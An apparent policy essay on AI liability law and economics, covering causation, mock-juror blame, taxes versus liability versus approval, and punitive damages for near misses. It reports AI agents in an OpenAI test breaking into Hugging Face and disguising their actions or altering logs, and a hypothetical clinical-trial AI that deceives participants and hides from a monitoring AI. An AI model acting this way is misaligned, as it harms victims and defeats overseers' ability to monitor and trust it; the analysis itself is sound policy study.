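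Few victims will find tracing as easy as in this case, where both companies kept detailed records, the victim was an expert, and OpenAI admitted its part once the records matched. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain why tracing is usually harder. The victim can see what an agent did, and the AI company can see which account was running it, but neither can see both. Investigators can combine this information in a single case, but every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents could cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

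### Proving that the model caused the harm

A victim who has found the source of the harm still has to prove causation, which has two parts in American law. Factual causation means the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate causation means the conduct and the harm were closely enough connected, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

Factual causation is simple in the Hugging Face case because the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test. The evidence on foreseeability is also strong. OpenAI itself says that agents had already reached the internet in May and used exposed Hugging Face credentials, and California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the federal computer fraud law. Unlike a negligence claim, such charges generally require intent, which would be hard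 to prove because the agents acted without instructions to attack anyone.

One company trained the models, ran them and set their task. More often, a developer supplies a model to a deployer, whose customers tell the model what to do, and each of the three can blame the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be "difficult to trace to specific design choices", partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects disputes over causation when nobody can explain a model's output, but doubts that this uncertainty will excuse ordinary carelessness.

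An AI system can cause harm even when none of its parts is defective. Suppose an agent uses one company's model, another's invoice reader and a third's payment service. Each works as its maker described, but together they pay a forged bill with a client's money. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that existing law leaves a gap here because nobody manufactured the combination. It adds that testing the combination is a public good, like safety research, so none of the companies has much reason to pay for it. The gap is smaller if the law makes the deployer strictly liable, because the deployer chose to use the agent.

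### Harms from the easiest to the hardest to trace

The table ranks six harms by how likely a victim is to win against the developer. The order is a judgement based on the evidence each harm leaves, because courts have decided too few cases to calculate success rates.

| Harm | Can the victim find a defendant? | What is hardest to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by an agent working for a business | Usually, by following the money | That the developer should pay as well as the business |
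| Injury caused by a chatbot's advice | Yes, from the saved conversation | That the person would otherwise have been unharmed |
| Weapon built with help from a hosted model | Only if investigators find the builder or the account | That the model made the difference |
| Attack using a modified open-weight model | Rarely | Which model it was, and that its original developer is responsible |
| Election disinformation | Sometimes, but often among many anonymous accounts | That it changed anything, and who lost by it |
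| Accident at a lab that hurried after a rival's release | Yes | That the rival's release was a legal cause |

If an AI agent steals to make money for its user, investigators can follow the money to the user and then to the user's account with the AI company. When a patient is harmed by relying on a chatbot's medical advice, the conversation record usually shows which company runs the chatbot and what the advice was. The parties are more likely to argue about whether the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

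Cases about weapons and planned cyberattacks require proof of more steps. If investigators catch the attacker 70% of the time, identify the model in half of those cases, and show that it mattered in 40% of the cases where they identify it, the developer pays in only 14% of cases, far below the 55% threshold in the shipping example. An attacker may also use several models. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. If either model alone would have been enough, each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts sometimes relax the but-for test in such cases, but they would first need to know what each model contributed.

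Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to analyse the intrusion. If the attacker had also run such a model on their own computers, no AI company would have held logs for Hugging Face to compare with its own. IISD, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models. Even if police later find the model on a suspect's computer, its developer can argue that someone else removed the safeguards. Developers know how easily users can do this and could foresee it, which weakens the argument. But it may still defeat a claim, especially if the attacker changed the model a great deal.

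Liability for disinformation is even harder to establish. One person can run many accounts that seem unconnected, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that people can often remove or alter the watermarks meant to identify AI-generated material. A candidate defamed by a fake video has an obvious claim against its maker, but a deceived voter can hardly prove that the election would have gone differently, let alone put a value on the loss.

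Racing is last for another reason. A court is unlikely to treat one company's release as the legal cause of a rival's accident, even if everybody knows that the release made the rival hurry. Weil gives the example of Meta and OpenAI.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Judges and jurors often decide legal causation by common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out. They may blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where people place the blame in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans.

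Each participant read two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

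Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They blamed it much more often when the deployer had a part in causing the harm. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI (73%), at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer once the AI was excluded. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%.

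The 73% includes people who scaled up the other three shares in proportion, without changing their view of who was most to blame. If such scaling counts as neutral, people assigned extra blame to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The 27% is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, but the 73% matters more to a victim who believes that the deployer should answer for everything its AI system does, because even proportional scaling reduces the award.

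The participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and argue with one another. Real jurors are also never given the option to blame the AI, so nobody can observe how much they would have blamed it. In two of the four cases the deployer had caused none of the harm, so moving blame to the user was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment still suggests that a developer may pay for less than its share of the harm even when the victim wins.

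### Foreign developers and governments

A victim who proves their case may still be unable to collect damages if the defendant's assets are abroad. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company. To collect damages, Hugging Face would also have had to persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment, or find company property outside China.

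*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes two more ordinary cases. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the dispute raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which law should apply. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open-weight model. Patients who receive bad advice can sue the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

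Courts can reduce this problem by holding the local deployer liable, since the deployer can then demand a lower price or a promise of repayment from the foreign developer. A foreign company that sells to local customers may also have local bank accounts or unpaid customer bills that a court can seize. Neither approach helps much when a developer gives its model away to people who run it privately.

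Governments are immune from many lawsuits. The US government allows claims for many kinds of carelessness but not for most policy decisions, and American law protects foreign states in most cases. Chocron and colleagues report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. The victims would have little chance of recovering money from China, so the AI company would be the more realistic defendant. A tax cannot do much about a government's own AI systems either, because the government would be taxing itself, and a foreign government would not pay.

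### Records and presumptions

A duty to keep records would help most where a company hosts the model. Chocron and colleagues suggest a way to search those records. An authorised investigator puts an unusual phrase, such as an invented reference number, where the AI agent will read it. The company then searches its logs from those few minutes for the phrase and finds the account running the agent. An operator who wants to avoid detection can strip out unusual phrases, so the investigator can instead use a combination of details that the agent needs for its task. In tests, searching for an unusual phrase almost always identified agents whose operators were not trying to hide.

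This works only while the agent is still active, and only if the AI company is honest and keeps its logs. It would have been little use if OpenAI had wanted to hide its part in the July attack. METR's staff could study the transcripts because OpenAI invited them to, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. California alleges that when it demanded records of other incidents, OpenAI supplied mostly public information and redacted messages. A useful law would therefore have to require companies to keep logs and give victims or an official access to them.

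The agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though the experiments were small. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, adds that the agents altered some logs but the team did not see them change the original record behind the transcripts. Companies should keep that record where their agents cannot reach it.

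Courts could also presume that a model caused the harm unless its developer proves otherwise. The EU considered an AI liability directive with such a presumption but never adopted it. A presumption is most reasonable where the developer has the logs and the victim does not, because it gives the developer a reason to keep them and hand them over. The publisher of an open-weight model has no logs of what strangers do with it, so it might have to pay for harm because it could not prove that its model wasn't the cause. A presumption also doesn't help a victim who does not know whose model was involved.

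### Dividing the bill

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Suppose the participant who raised the victim's share to 25% was deciding a case about a $100,000 loss, and the user had no money. The deployer would pay $30,000 if each defendant owed only its own share, and $75,000 under joint and several liability. The victim would still bear the $25,000 that the participant assigned to them.

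Jurors who know the rule may invent fault by a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the experiment's last round, participants learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the threshold for that larger change, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. This is reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For joint and several liability, its estimates range from a 6-point fall to an 8-point rise in findings that favoured the victim.

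Nevada and Oregon normally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share of the damages, but they keep joint and several liability for some pollution cases, where victims also struggle to separate one company's contribution from another's. Joint and several liability can be hard on a small deployer, which might owe the whole award because of a minor mistake. If a defendant cannot pay, some courts divide its share among the others in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, this raised two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Illinois also divides the share of a defendant that is immune from suit, such as a government, so the victim need not bear it.

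Courts normally award the full loss if the probability that the defendant caused it is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. When nobody can tell whether an AI model made the difference, a court could instead make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that it did. Suppose a cyberattack would do $100 million of damage and has a 10% chance of succeeding without AI. One model raises the chance to 15% and another raises it to 25%. If an attack using the first model succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is about 33%. For the second model, the probability is 60%. The table compares what the developer would owe under the two rules, in millions of dollars, assuming investigators always identify the model.

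| Chance of success with the model | Expected harm the model adds | Expected payment under the usual rule | Expected payment under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 15 | 25 | 15 |

The usual rule charges one developer nothing and the other too much, while proportional liability charges both the right amount. But proportional liability requires the court to estimate how likely the attack was to succeed without the model. Weil sees a similar difficulty in a tax, although the court can at least examine what the attacker asked and what the model answered.

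A court can also divide liability proportionally when it does not know which company caused the harm. In 1980, California's highest court allowed women injured by the drug DES to seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The pills were essentially the same, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. If courts divided the cost of an untraceable attack by market share, a careful developer would pay for harm caused by careless rivals, and its own safeguards would barely reduce what it owed.

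## When developers cannot pay or do not believe in the risk

Even if a court can trace every harm to its source, it can't collect more than the developer has. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so once a company has paid out everything it owns, the rest of the loss stays with the victims. An injurer that can't pay the full damages it might owe is called judgment-proof, and it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm it can't pay for.

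If a company worth $50 billion has an AI system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so it expects to pay $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company would not buy it.

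In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, a firm's expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a suit, times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If victims of the $1 trillion disaster won only half the time, the company would expect to pay $0.25 billion. It also saves nothing by making a disaster smaller unless the damage falls below its $50 billion in assets. Cutting the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would prevent 90% of the loss, but the company would still go bankrupt and pay the same amount.

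The company could afford a $10 billion tax. If the state halved the tax for companies with the safeguard, the company would spend $2 billion on it to save $5 billion in tax. The state would have to know that the risk was 1%, but it wouldn't have to collect $1 trillion from anyone.

The problem also exists outside AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) defends a legal cap on what AI developers owe on the grounds that their solvency already limits what they pay. That argument is reasonable for a cap above the developer's assets, but a lower cap would further weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

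Weil accepts that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, that small chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the expected gain of $50 billion. The company would still take the bet because it would bear almost none of the loss. Weil's main remedy is to make developers pay extra damages after near misses.

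### When a developer releases a system and when it should

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares payment before harm with payment after it when the developer's ability to pay is limited. Some of the paper's results have changed over several revisions, and the comparison is clearest in the September 2024 version.

One developer sells licences for an AI system to a population of *N* people. Each licence does a little harm to everyone, including people who didn't buy one, for example by polarising public opinion. Let *v* be what a licence is worth to its user, minus any harm the user expects to suffer from it, and let *h* be the expected harm that one licence does to each person. The developer has no competitors, so it charges *v* for each licence, and it suffers *h* from each one like everyone else.

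The developer therefore releases the system if *v* is at least *h*. Society gains from the release only if *v* is at least (*N* + 1) × *h*, because each licence harms *N* other people as well as the developer.

With 99 people and a licence worth $100, releasing the system is good for society only if the expected harm to each person is at most $1 per licence. The developer is willing to release it until that harm reaches $100, so between $1 and $100 it sells a system that does more harm than good.

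The developer can also test the system on a few people before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. Say each licence is worth $100, and there is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case each licence does $100 of harm to each of 100 people. The expected harm is $200 a licence, so releasing the system at once would cost society $100 a licence on average. If a small test would reveal the danger, testing first is better for society, because it gives a 98% chance of a safe product worth $100 a licence. The developer sees no need to test, because its own expected harm is only $2 a licence.

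### Paying after the harm and paying before it

An ex post charge makes the developer pay for the actual harm to the other 99 people. It works like strict liability when every victim wins in court. If the system has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the developer expects to pay $198 a licence and to suffer $2 of harm itself. The total of $200 is more than the $100 it would earn, so it doesn't release the system. More generally, the charge makes the developer's expected gain equal to society's, so the developer makes the decisions about testing and release that are best for society.

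This result depends on the developer being able to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues next assume that it can't pay more than its revenue, which is $100 a licence. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the developer should pay $9,900 a licence but pays only $100. With a 2% chance of danger, the expected payment falls from $198 to $2 a licence, and the developer releases the system.

An ex ante tax charges the developer for the expected harm before anyone knows whether the system is dangerous. The tax on the same system should be $198 a licence, but the limit reduces it to $100, which is the developer's entire revenue from the licence. The developer would make no money and still suffer $2 of harm, so it keeps the system off the market.

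The limit reduces the tax only when the expected harm to the other 99 people is more than the licence is worth, and a system that harmful should not be released anyway. The table compares the policies in dollars per licence.

| Policy | Developer's expected gain at a 0.6% chance of danger | Developer's expected gain at a 2% chance | Highest chance at which it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 99.40 | 98 | 100% |
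| Ex post charge, paid in full | 40 | −100 | 1% |
| Ex post charge, limited to revenue | 98.80 | 96 | 50% |
| Ex ante tax, limited to revenue | 40 | −2 | 1% |
| Society's expected gain | 40 | −100 | 1% |

Under limited liability, the developer would release a system with a nearly 50% chance of being dangerous, although society should accept no more than 1%. This is the strongest theoretical result against relying on liability for catastrophic risk. Faster courts and better evidence would not help, since the example assumes that every victim wins. The tax avoids the problem because the developer also pays it in the 98% of cases where nothing goes wrong.

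A developer with other assets would be more careful. If it could pay ten times its revenue from the system, it would not release the system once the chance of danger reached about 9%. So a large technology company is easier to deter than a start-up, but even its assets are small compared with the worst harms.

The comparison favors the tax because it assumes that the state knows the chance of danger. A rough estimate can be enough, as in the earlier $20 billion example. If the true chance is 2%, a tax based on any estimate above about 0.99% stops the release. But an official who estimated the chance at 0.5% would charge $49.50, and the developer would go ahead. An official who estimated a 0.6% risk at 2% would keep a useful product off the market.

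The model also leaves out precautions that officials can't see. Shavell considers it one of liability's main advantages that it encourages companies to take these. In the $50 billion example, a hidden precaution that cost $0.2 billion and halved the risk would save the company $0.25 billion in expected damages, so the company would take it under liability but not under a tax that ignored it. Liability gives even a company that could pay only a twentieth of the harm some reason to be careful, so a tax for catastrophic risk would work better alongside liability than in place of it.

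Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) found a flaw in the ex ante tax that the 2024 revision had missed. The tax still leads to the right decision about the final release, but a developer that can't pay more than its revenue tests on too many people. For a system with a 2% chance of being dangerous, one more tester adds $200 of expected harm and a licence worth $100, so society loses $100. The tax takes the developer's revenue but no more, so the extra tester costs the developer only the $2 of harm it suffers itself. Testing on too many people is usually a smaller mistake than releasing to everyone, though the two could be equally bad if only a huge test would reveal the danger.

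### A developer that expects nothing to go wrong

Weil argues that liability works well even when people disagree about AI's risks. A legislature that wants to regulate AI has to agree in advance on how much risk to accept, while a court only has to rule on the harm in the case before it. This makes a liability law easier to pass and apply. But a developer that thinks a disaster is nearly impossible will expect to pay almost nothing, so the law will hardly deter it.

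Inability to pay makes this worse, as Shavell also finds. If the $50 billion company thinks the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, it expects to pay $50 million for $10 billion of expected harm. Overestimating the risk raises its expected payment, but the company would have to think a disaster 20% likely before that payment matched the true expected harm.

In the AXRP interview, Weil agrees that an executive who dismisses the risk would worry less about liability, and gives Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an example. He relies on compulsory insurance to bring in someone more cautious. He also thinks no policy short of banning the most powerful systems can be expected to prevent a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

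An ex ante tax depends much less on the developer's beliefs. Let *hₛ* be the harm that society expects one licence to do to each person, and *h_d* the harm that the developer expects. Society's expected gain from a licence is

*v* − (*N* + 1) × *hₛ*

Under an ex post charge that it can pay in full, the developer uses its own estimate both for the payment and for the harm to itself. It expects to gain

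*v* − (*N* + 1) × *h_d*

Under an ex ante tax, the state uses society's estimate to set the payment, and only the harm to the developer itself depends on the developer's estimate. The developer expects to gain

*v* − *N* × *hₛ* − *h_d*

Under the ex post charge, a release therefore looks better to the developer than to society by (*N* + 1) × (*hₛ* − *h_d*). Under the ex ante tax, the difference is only *hₛ* − *h_d*. With 99 people, the developer's optimism creates a difference 100 times as large under the ex post charge as under the tax, and in a country of millions it would be millions of times as large.

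The 2024 revision obscures this difference. To correct for a developer who is too optimistic, Guerreiro and colleagues add *hₛ* − *h_d* per licence to both charges. This is right for the ex ante tax, but the correction to the ex post charge appears to lack a factor of *N* + 1. The 2026 version confirms this by including the factor in its formula for the distortion under the ex post charge.

The table shows how much the missing factor matters if society puts the chance of danger at 2% and the developer puts it at 0.5%. Amounts are in dollars per licence and assume the developer can pay in full.

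| Charge | Developer's expected gain | Does it release? | Difference from society's expected gain of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 50 | Yes | 150 |
| Ex post, with the correction printed in 2024 | 48.50 | Yes | 148.50 |
| Ex post, with the correction multiplied by *N* + 1 | −100 | No | 0 |
| Ex ante, on society's estimate | −98.50 | No | 1.50 |

Even under an ex ante tax, a developer that is optimistic about the results will also test on too many people, because it values the test more than society does. If society puts the system's chance of passing at 50% and the developer puts it at 90%, the developer values the test at 1.8 times what society does.

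### If the developer is right

The authors assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society, and they judge every policy by society's beliefs. This favours the ex ante tax. If the developer is right that the chance of danger is 0.5%, each licence does $50 of expected harm and is worth $100, so society would gain $50 per licence. The tax would block the release, while the ex post charge would allow it.

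Someone who doesn't know which side is right can still compare the two charges. The ex post charge leads to a release, which gains society $50 a licence if the developer is right and loses $100 if it is wrong. The tax prevents the release, so society neither gains nor loses. The ex post charge is therefore better only if the developer is more than two-thirds likely to be right, assuming it could pay for all the harm.

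Developers know their own systems best, which is a reason to trust their judgment of the risk. But a developer that underestimates the danger is more likely to release its system, so the companies that release systems may be too optimistic on average, even if developers as a group are not.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers after harm occurs works well when developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. They think this helps explain why the United States has relied more on liability, while Europe has moved towards bans and testing before release. These conditions are plausible for a faulty customer-service agent. In the case of a catastrophe, developers may still know more than regulators, but people disagree about the risk and nobody could pay for the harm.

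### Why the economists prefer testing and approval

The 2024 revision concludes that both the ex ante tax and the ex post charge are "unworkable in an AI context". The ex post charge fails when the developer can't pay. The ex ante tax would be hard to enforce because it could require a very large payment for harm that never happens. The ideal version of either charge also depends on what the developer believes, and the developer has a reason to lie about that.

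The corrected algebra makes this last objection much weaker for the ex ante tax. In the example, the ideal tax on a developer that puts the chance of danger at 0.5% is $199.50 a licence. If the developer pretended to agree with society's 2%, it would owe $198, so the lie would save it $1.50, compared with $150 under the ex post charge. A state that used the simple ex ante tax and ignored the developer's beliefs would rarely get the release decision wrong.

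The 2026 version shows that a tax can lead to the right final release decision whatever the developer believes. The state charges nothing if it expects the system to do more good than harm, and takes all the revenue otherwise. The remaining problem is much narrower than "unworkable" suggests: no single tax rate can make every developer run a test of the right size, because more optimistic developers want larger tests.

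A tax that takes either nothing or everything works much like a permit, and Guerreiro and colleagues recommend regulating testing and release directly. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system at once or must test it on a limited number of people. If there is a test, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or order the developer to withdraw it. This approach works whatever the developer believes about the risk, because an optimistic developer always wants to sell at least as many licences as the regulator allows. It also works if the developer has no money, because it does not require anyone to pay for the harm.

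Regulators already use limited releases in other industries. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted similar schemes. American and German regulators do something similar with self-driving cars. Some AI developers also limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model, to learn about the risks before a wider release. In the economists' model, an unregulated developer limits a release this way only when it fears harm to itself.

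Testing is less useful when a developer cannot withdraw a system after release, as with AI models that anyone can download. The regulator must then allow or forbid the release based only on evidence available beforehand. A test can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a small test may miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use the system.

### What approval leaves out

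A regulator needs much the same information to approve a system as to tax it. Weil uses this point against both policies. If officials could reliably measure a system's risk before release, they could simply decide whether to allow it, but he thinks they can't measure it reliably. The 2024 revision cites a count of 81 large AI models, of which companies had built 71 on their own and governments only two. It concedes that governments would need to invest heavily in computers and expertise.

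A tax has an advantage when officials don't know what a system is worth. For example, two systems might each do $60 of expected harm per licence, with one worth $100 to its users and the other $40, and only the developers know which is which. A tax equal to the harm stops the second system and lets the first go ahead. An official who must treat them alike would approve both, because their average value is $70, and society would gain half as much. This advantage doesn't appear in the economists' model because it assumes that the regulator knows how valuable the system is.

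Approval can also lead developers to build systems that are too risky. In the 2024 revision, before the regulator sees the system, the developer decides how innovative to make it, and more innovative systems are more uncertain. Once the system is approved, the developer pays nothing for the harm that remains. The next table gives an example in dollars per licence, again with 99 people.

| Design | Value to the user | Total expected harm | Society's gain | Developer's gain under approval | Developer's gain under an ex ante tax |
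|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 20 | 80 | 99.80 | 80 |
| Ambitious | 110 | 60 | 50 | 109.40 | 50 |

Both designs do more good than harm, so the regulator would approve either. The developer builds the ambitious one, which leaves society $30 worse off per licence than the cautious one would. A negligence rule has the same weakness.

If the regulator announced that it would approve only the cautious design and the developer built the ambitious one anyway, refusing approval would cost society $50 a licence, so the regulator would be tempted to give in. A developer that expects this will ignore the threat. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the regulator has a reason to abandon it later. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore describe testing and approval as a way to limit the damage, not as an ideal policy.

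Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) and the 2026 version are more favourable, finding that testing and approval give the best possible result. But in these later versions the developer has already designed the system, so it can't choose a design that is too risky. They don't show that the earlier problem can be solved.

Weil also objects that approval gives a developer little reason to keep making a system safer once it is on the market, while liability lasts as long as the system is in use. This matters if the developer learns of a new danger after release and the regulator doesn't.

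In an early version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. They found that when testing is cheap, this comes close to the best result, even if developers can't pay for all the harm. Testing would catch some of the systems that limited liability fails to deter, and liability would give developers a reason to reduce smaller harms that they can pay for. To approve a system, a regulator must also estimate the harm that remains, and it could use that estimate to set a tax. In the example, that tax would lead the developer to choose the cautious design.

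## Punitive damages for near misses

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to collect the damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes to "pull forward" the payment into smaller cases. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, its victims can sue, and the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

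In Weil's main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, at a loss of $100,000 each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried the same risk as in Weil's tax example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, or $20 million for each injured participant.

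He treats the trial as a near miss because the company was lucky in how the system failed. Perhaps the system had no goal beyond finishing the trial. A system with larger goals might have concealed its dishonesty until it could do far more damage, and the company probably couldn't have been sure which kind it was using.

### How large the award has to be

An award of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to happen. If 5% of such deployments end in one, the company expects to pay $100 million for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. The award would have to be $40 billion, or $400 million for each participant, to bring the expected payment up to $2 billion. The same correction applies to an injurer that often escapes suit. If the victims of a near miss won only half their cases, the award would have to double to $80 billion.

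Weil's formula makes this correction, but his explanation of the formula undoes it. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets each victim's punitive damages at

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction equals 1 if every injury is equally relevant to the catastrophe.

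With a 5% chance of $10 million in injuries, *C*ₜ is $500,000. One participant's $100,000 is a fifth of that, so each participant receives $400 million and the company pays the correct $40 billion. But Weil then describes estimating *C*ₜ as finding out how much compensable harm the system has "actually done". That is $10 million, which reduces each participant's share to 1% and the total to $2 billion. The clinical trial example matches this second reading, under which the company would pay for only a twentieth of the risk. It would still pay far more than under compensatory damages alone, which would cost it an expected $500,000.

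The correct award may be too large to collect, which brings back the problem Weil set out to solve. A developer with $50 billion could pay a $40 billion award. But if only 1% of deployments ended in a near miss, the award would have to be $200 billion. The developer could pay at most $50 billion of that, so its expected payment would be at most $0.5 billion for $2 billion of risk.

The developer can pay in full only if near misses are common enough compared with catastrophes. A $1 trillion catastrophe costs 20 times what this developer owns, so a near miss has to be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe kills 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each, a near miss has to be at least 1.6 million times as likely. The proposal can therefore cover a large industrial disaster much more fully than human extinction.

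In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that an award for a large enough risk would be too big to pay. He also leaves open how large a harm must be to be uninsurable. His paper assumes a threshold of $1 trillion, although he understands that insurance policies now cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by showing that it could insure itself for more.

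Awards of this size could also tempt people to seek out or exaggerate an injury, since a participant who lost $100,000 might receive $400 million. Weil suggests that legislatures divert part of the money to an AI safety fund. The developer would still pay the same amount, so its incentive would not change, but victims would need to keep enough to make suing worthwhile.

### Which injuries count most

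AI systems also make ordinary mistakes, and a company should not owe billions in punitive damages for a misprinted invoice. The last part of Weil's formula therefore gives more weight to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. *E*ₚ is the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions cut the victim's expected harm by 1%, and *E*ₐ is its average across all the injuries. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

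If the clinical trial system is expected to do equal amounts of harm by deceiving participants and by sending wrong bills, and *E*ₚ is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the bills, the average *E*ₚ is 0.6. Of the $2 billion in expected punitive damages, about $1.67 billion would go to the people deceived and $0.33 billion to the people wrongly billed.

If juries estimated everything perfectly, this weighting would change who received the money but not how much the company expected to pay. The weighting affects the company's incentives when a jury fails to notice that the company has become more careful and keeps using the old estimates. The company can then reduce its payments only by having fewer accidents. Halving the deception would save it about $830 million and prevent $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, while halving the billing errors would save it about $170 million and prevent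 $200 million. Without the weighting, either improvement would save the company $500 million, so it might spend its money on reducing billing errors instead of deception.

### Missing and suppressed near misses

The proposal does little about a catastrophe that comes without warning. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible damage without anyone catching it first. Weil replied that the proposal needs only a high probability of a near miss before a given system causes a catastrophe. In principle, no near misses have to occur, because companies that expect to pay for them may prevent them all.

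*Foom Liability*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a reason to expect many near misses. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Many particular things would have to go wrong together for this to kill everyone. Hanson thinks that scenarios in which one of them doesn't happen, such as when a system tries to hide its plans and fails, should be much more common. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much more common, and the ratio would have to be enormous for punitive damages on near misses to cover the harm of extinction.

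Weil mentions an AI system that defrauds people to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down. The OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 may be a milder case, since Porcaro calls the reported loss of data "fairly benign" in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). Weil says he doesn't know whether some kinds of catastrophe would happen without near misses, but he would want other policies for any that did.

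A developer might also make near misses rarer without reducing the danger. It could train a model until it stopped lying in anything resembling a clinical trial but would still lie when it had more to gain. If this cut the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1%, Weil's formula would raise the award from $40 billion to $200 billion, so the expected payment would stay at $2 billion. But a developer with $50 billion could pay no more than that, so its expected payment would fall by $1.5 billion, to $0.5 billion, even though the risk of catastrophe had not fallen.

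A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe but left near misses as common as before would save the same developer only $1 billion. The developer might therefore prefer to suppress the near misses. Weil acknowledges this danger but sees no strong reason to expect it. The arithmetic is a strong reason to expect it, at least from developers that would go bankrupt before paying the full award.

### What the jury has to estimate

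Weil's proposal requires the jury to estimate *N*, the same $2 billion that a tax office would have to estimate before the release. That estimate made a tax difficult, and to apply the whole formula, the jury also has to estimate the chance of a near miss and the link between each kind of injury and the catastrophe. Unlike the tax office, though, the jury has the accident as evidence.

Weil would have experts test the system for each way it could cause a catastrophe. They would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing one that way, and then the chance that a capable system would do so. If these are 10% and 2% for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion. The experts would add up the expected harm for all the ways they tested. The total would be a minimum, because they might have missed some.

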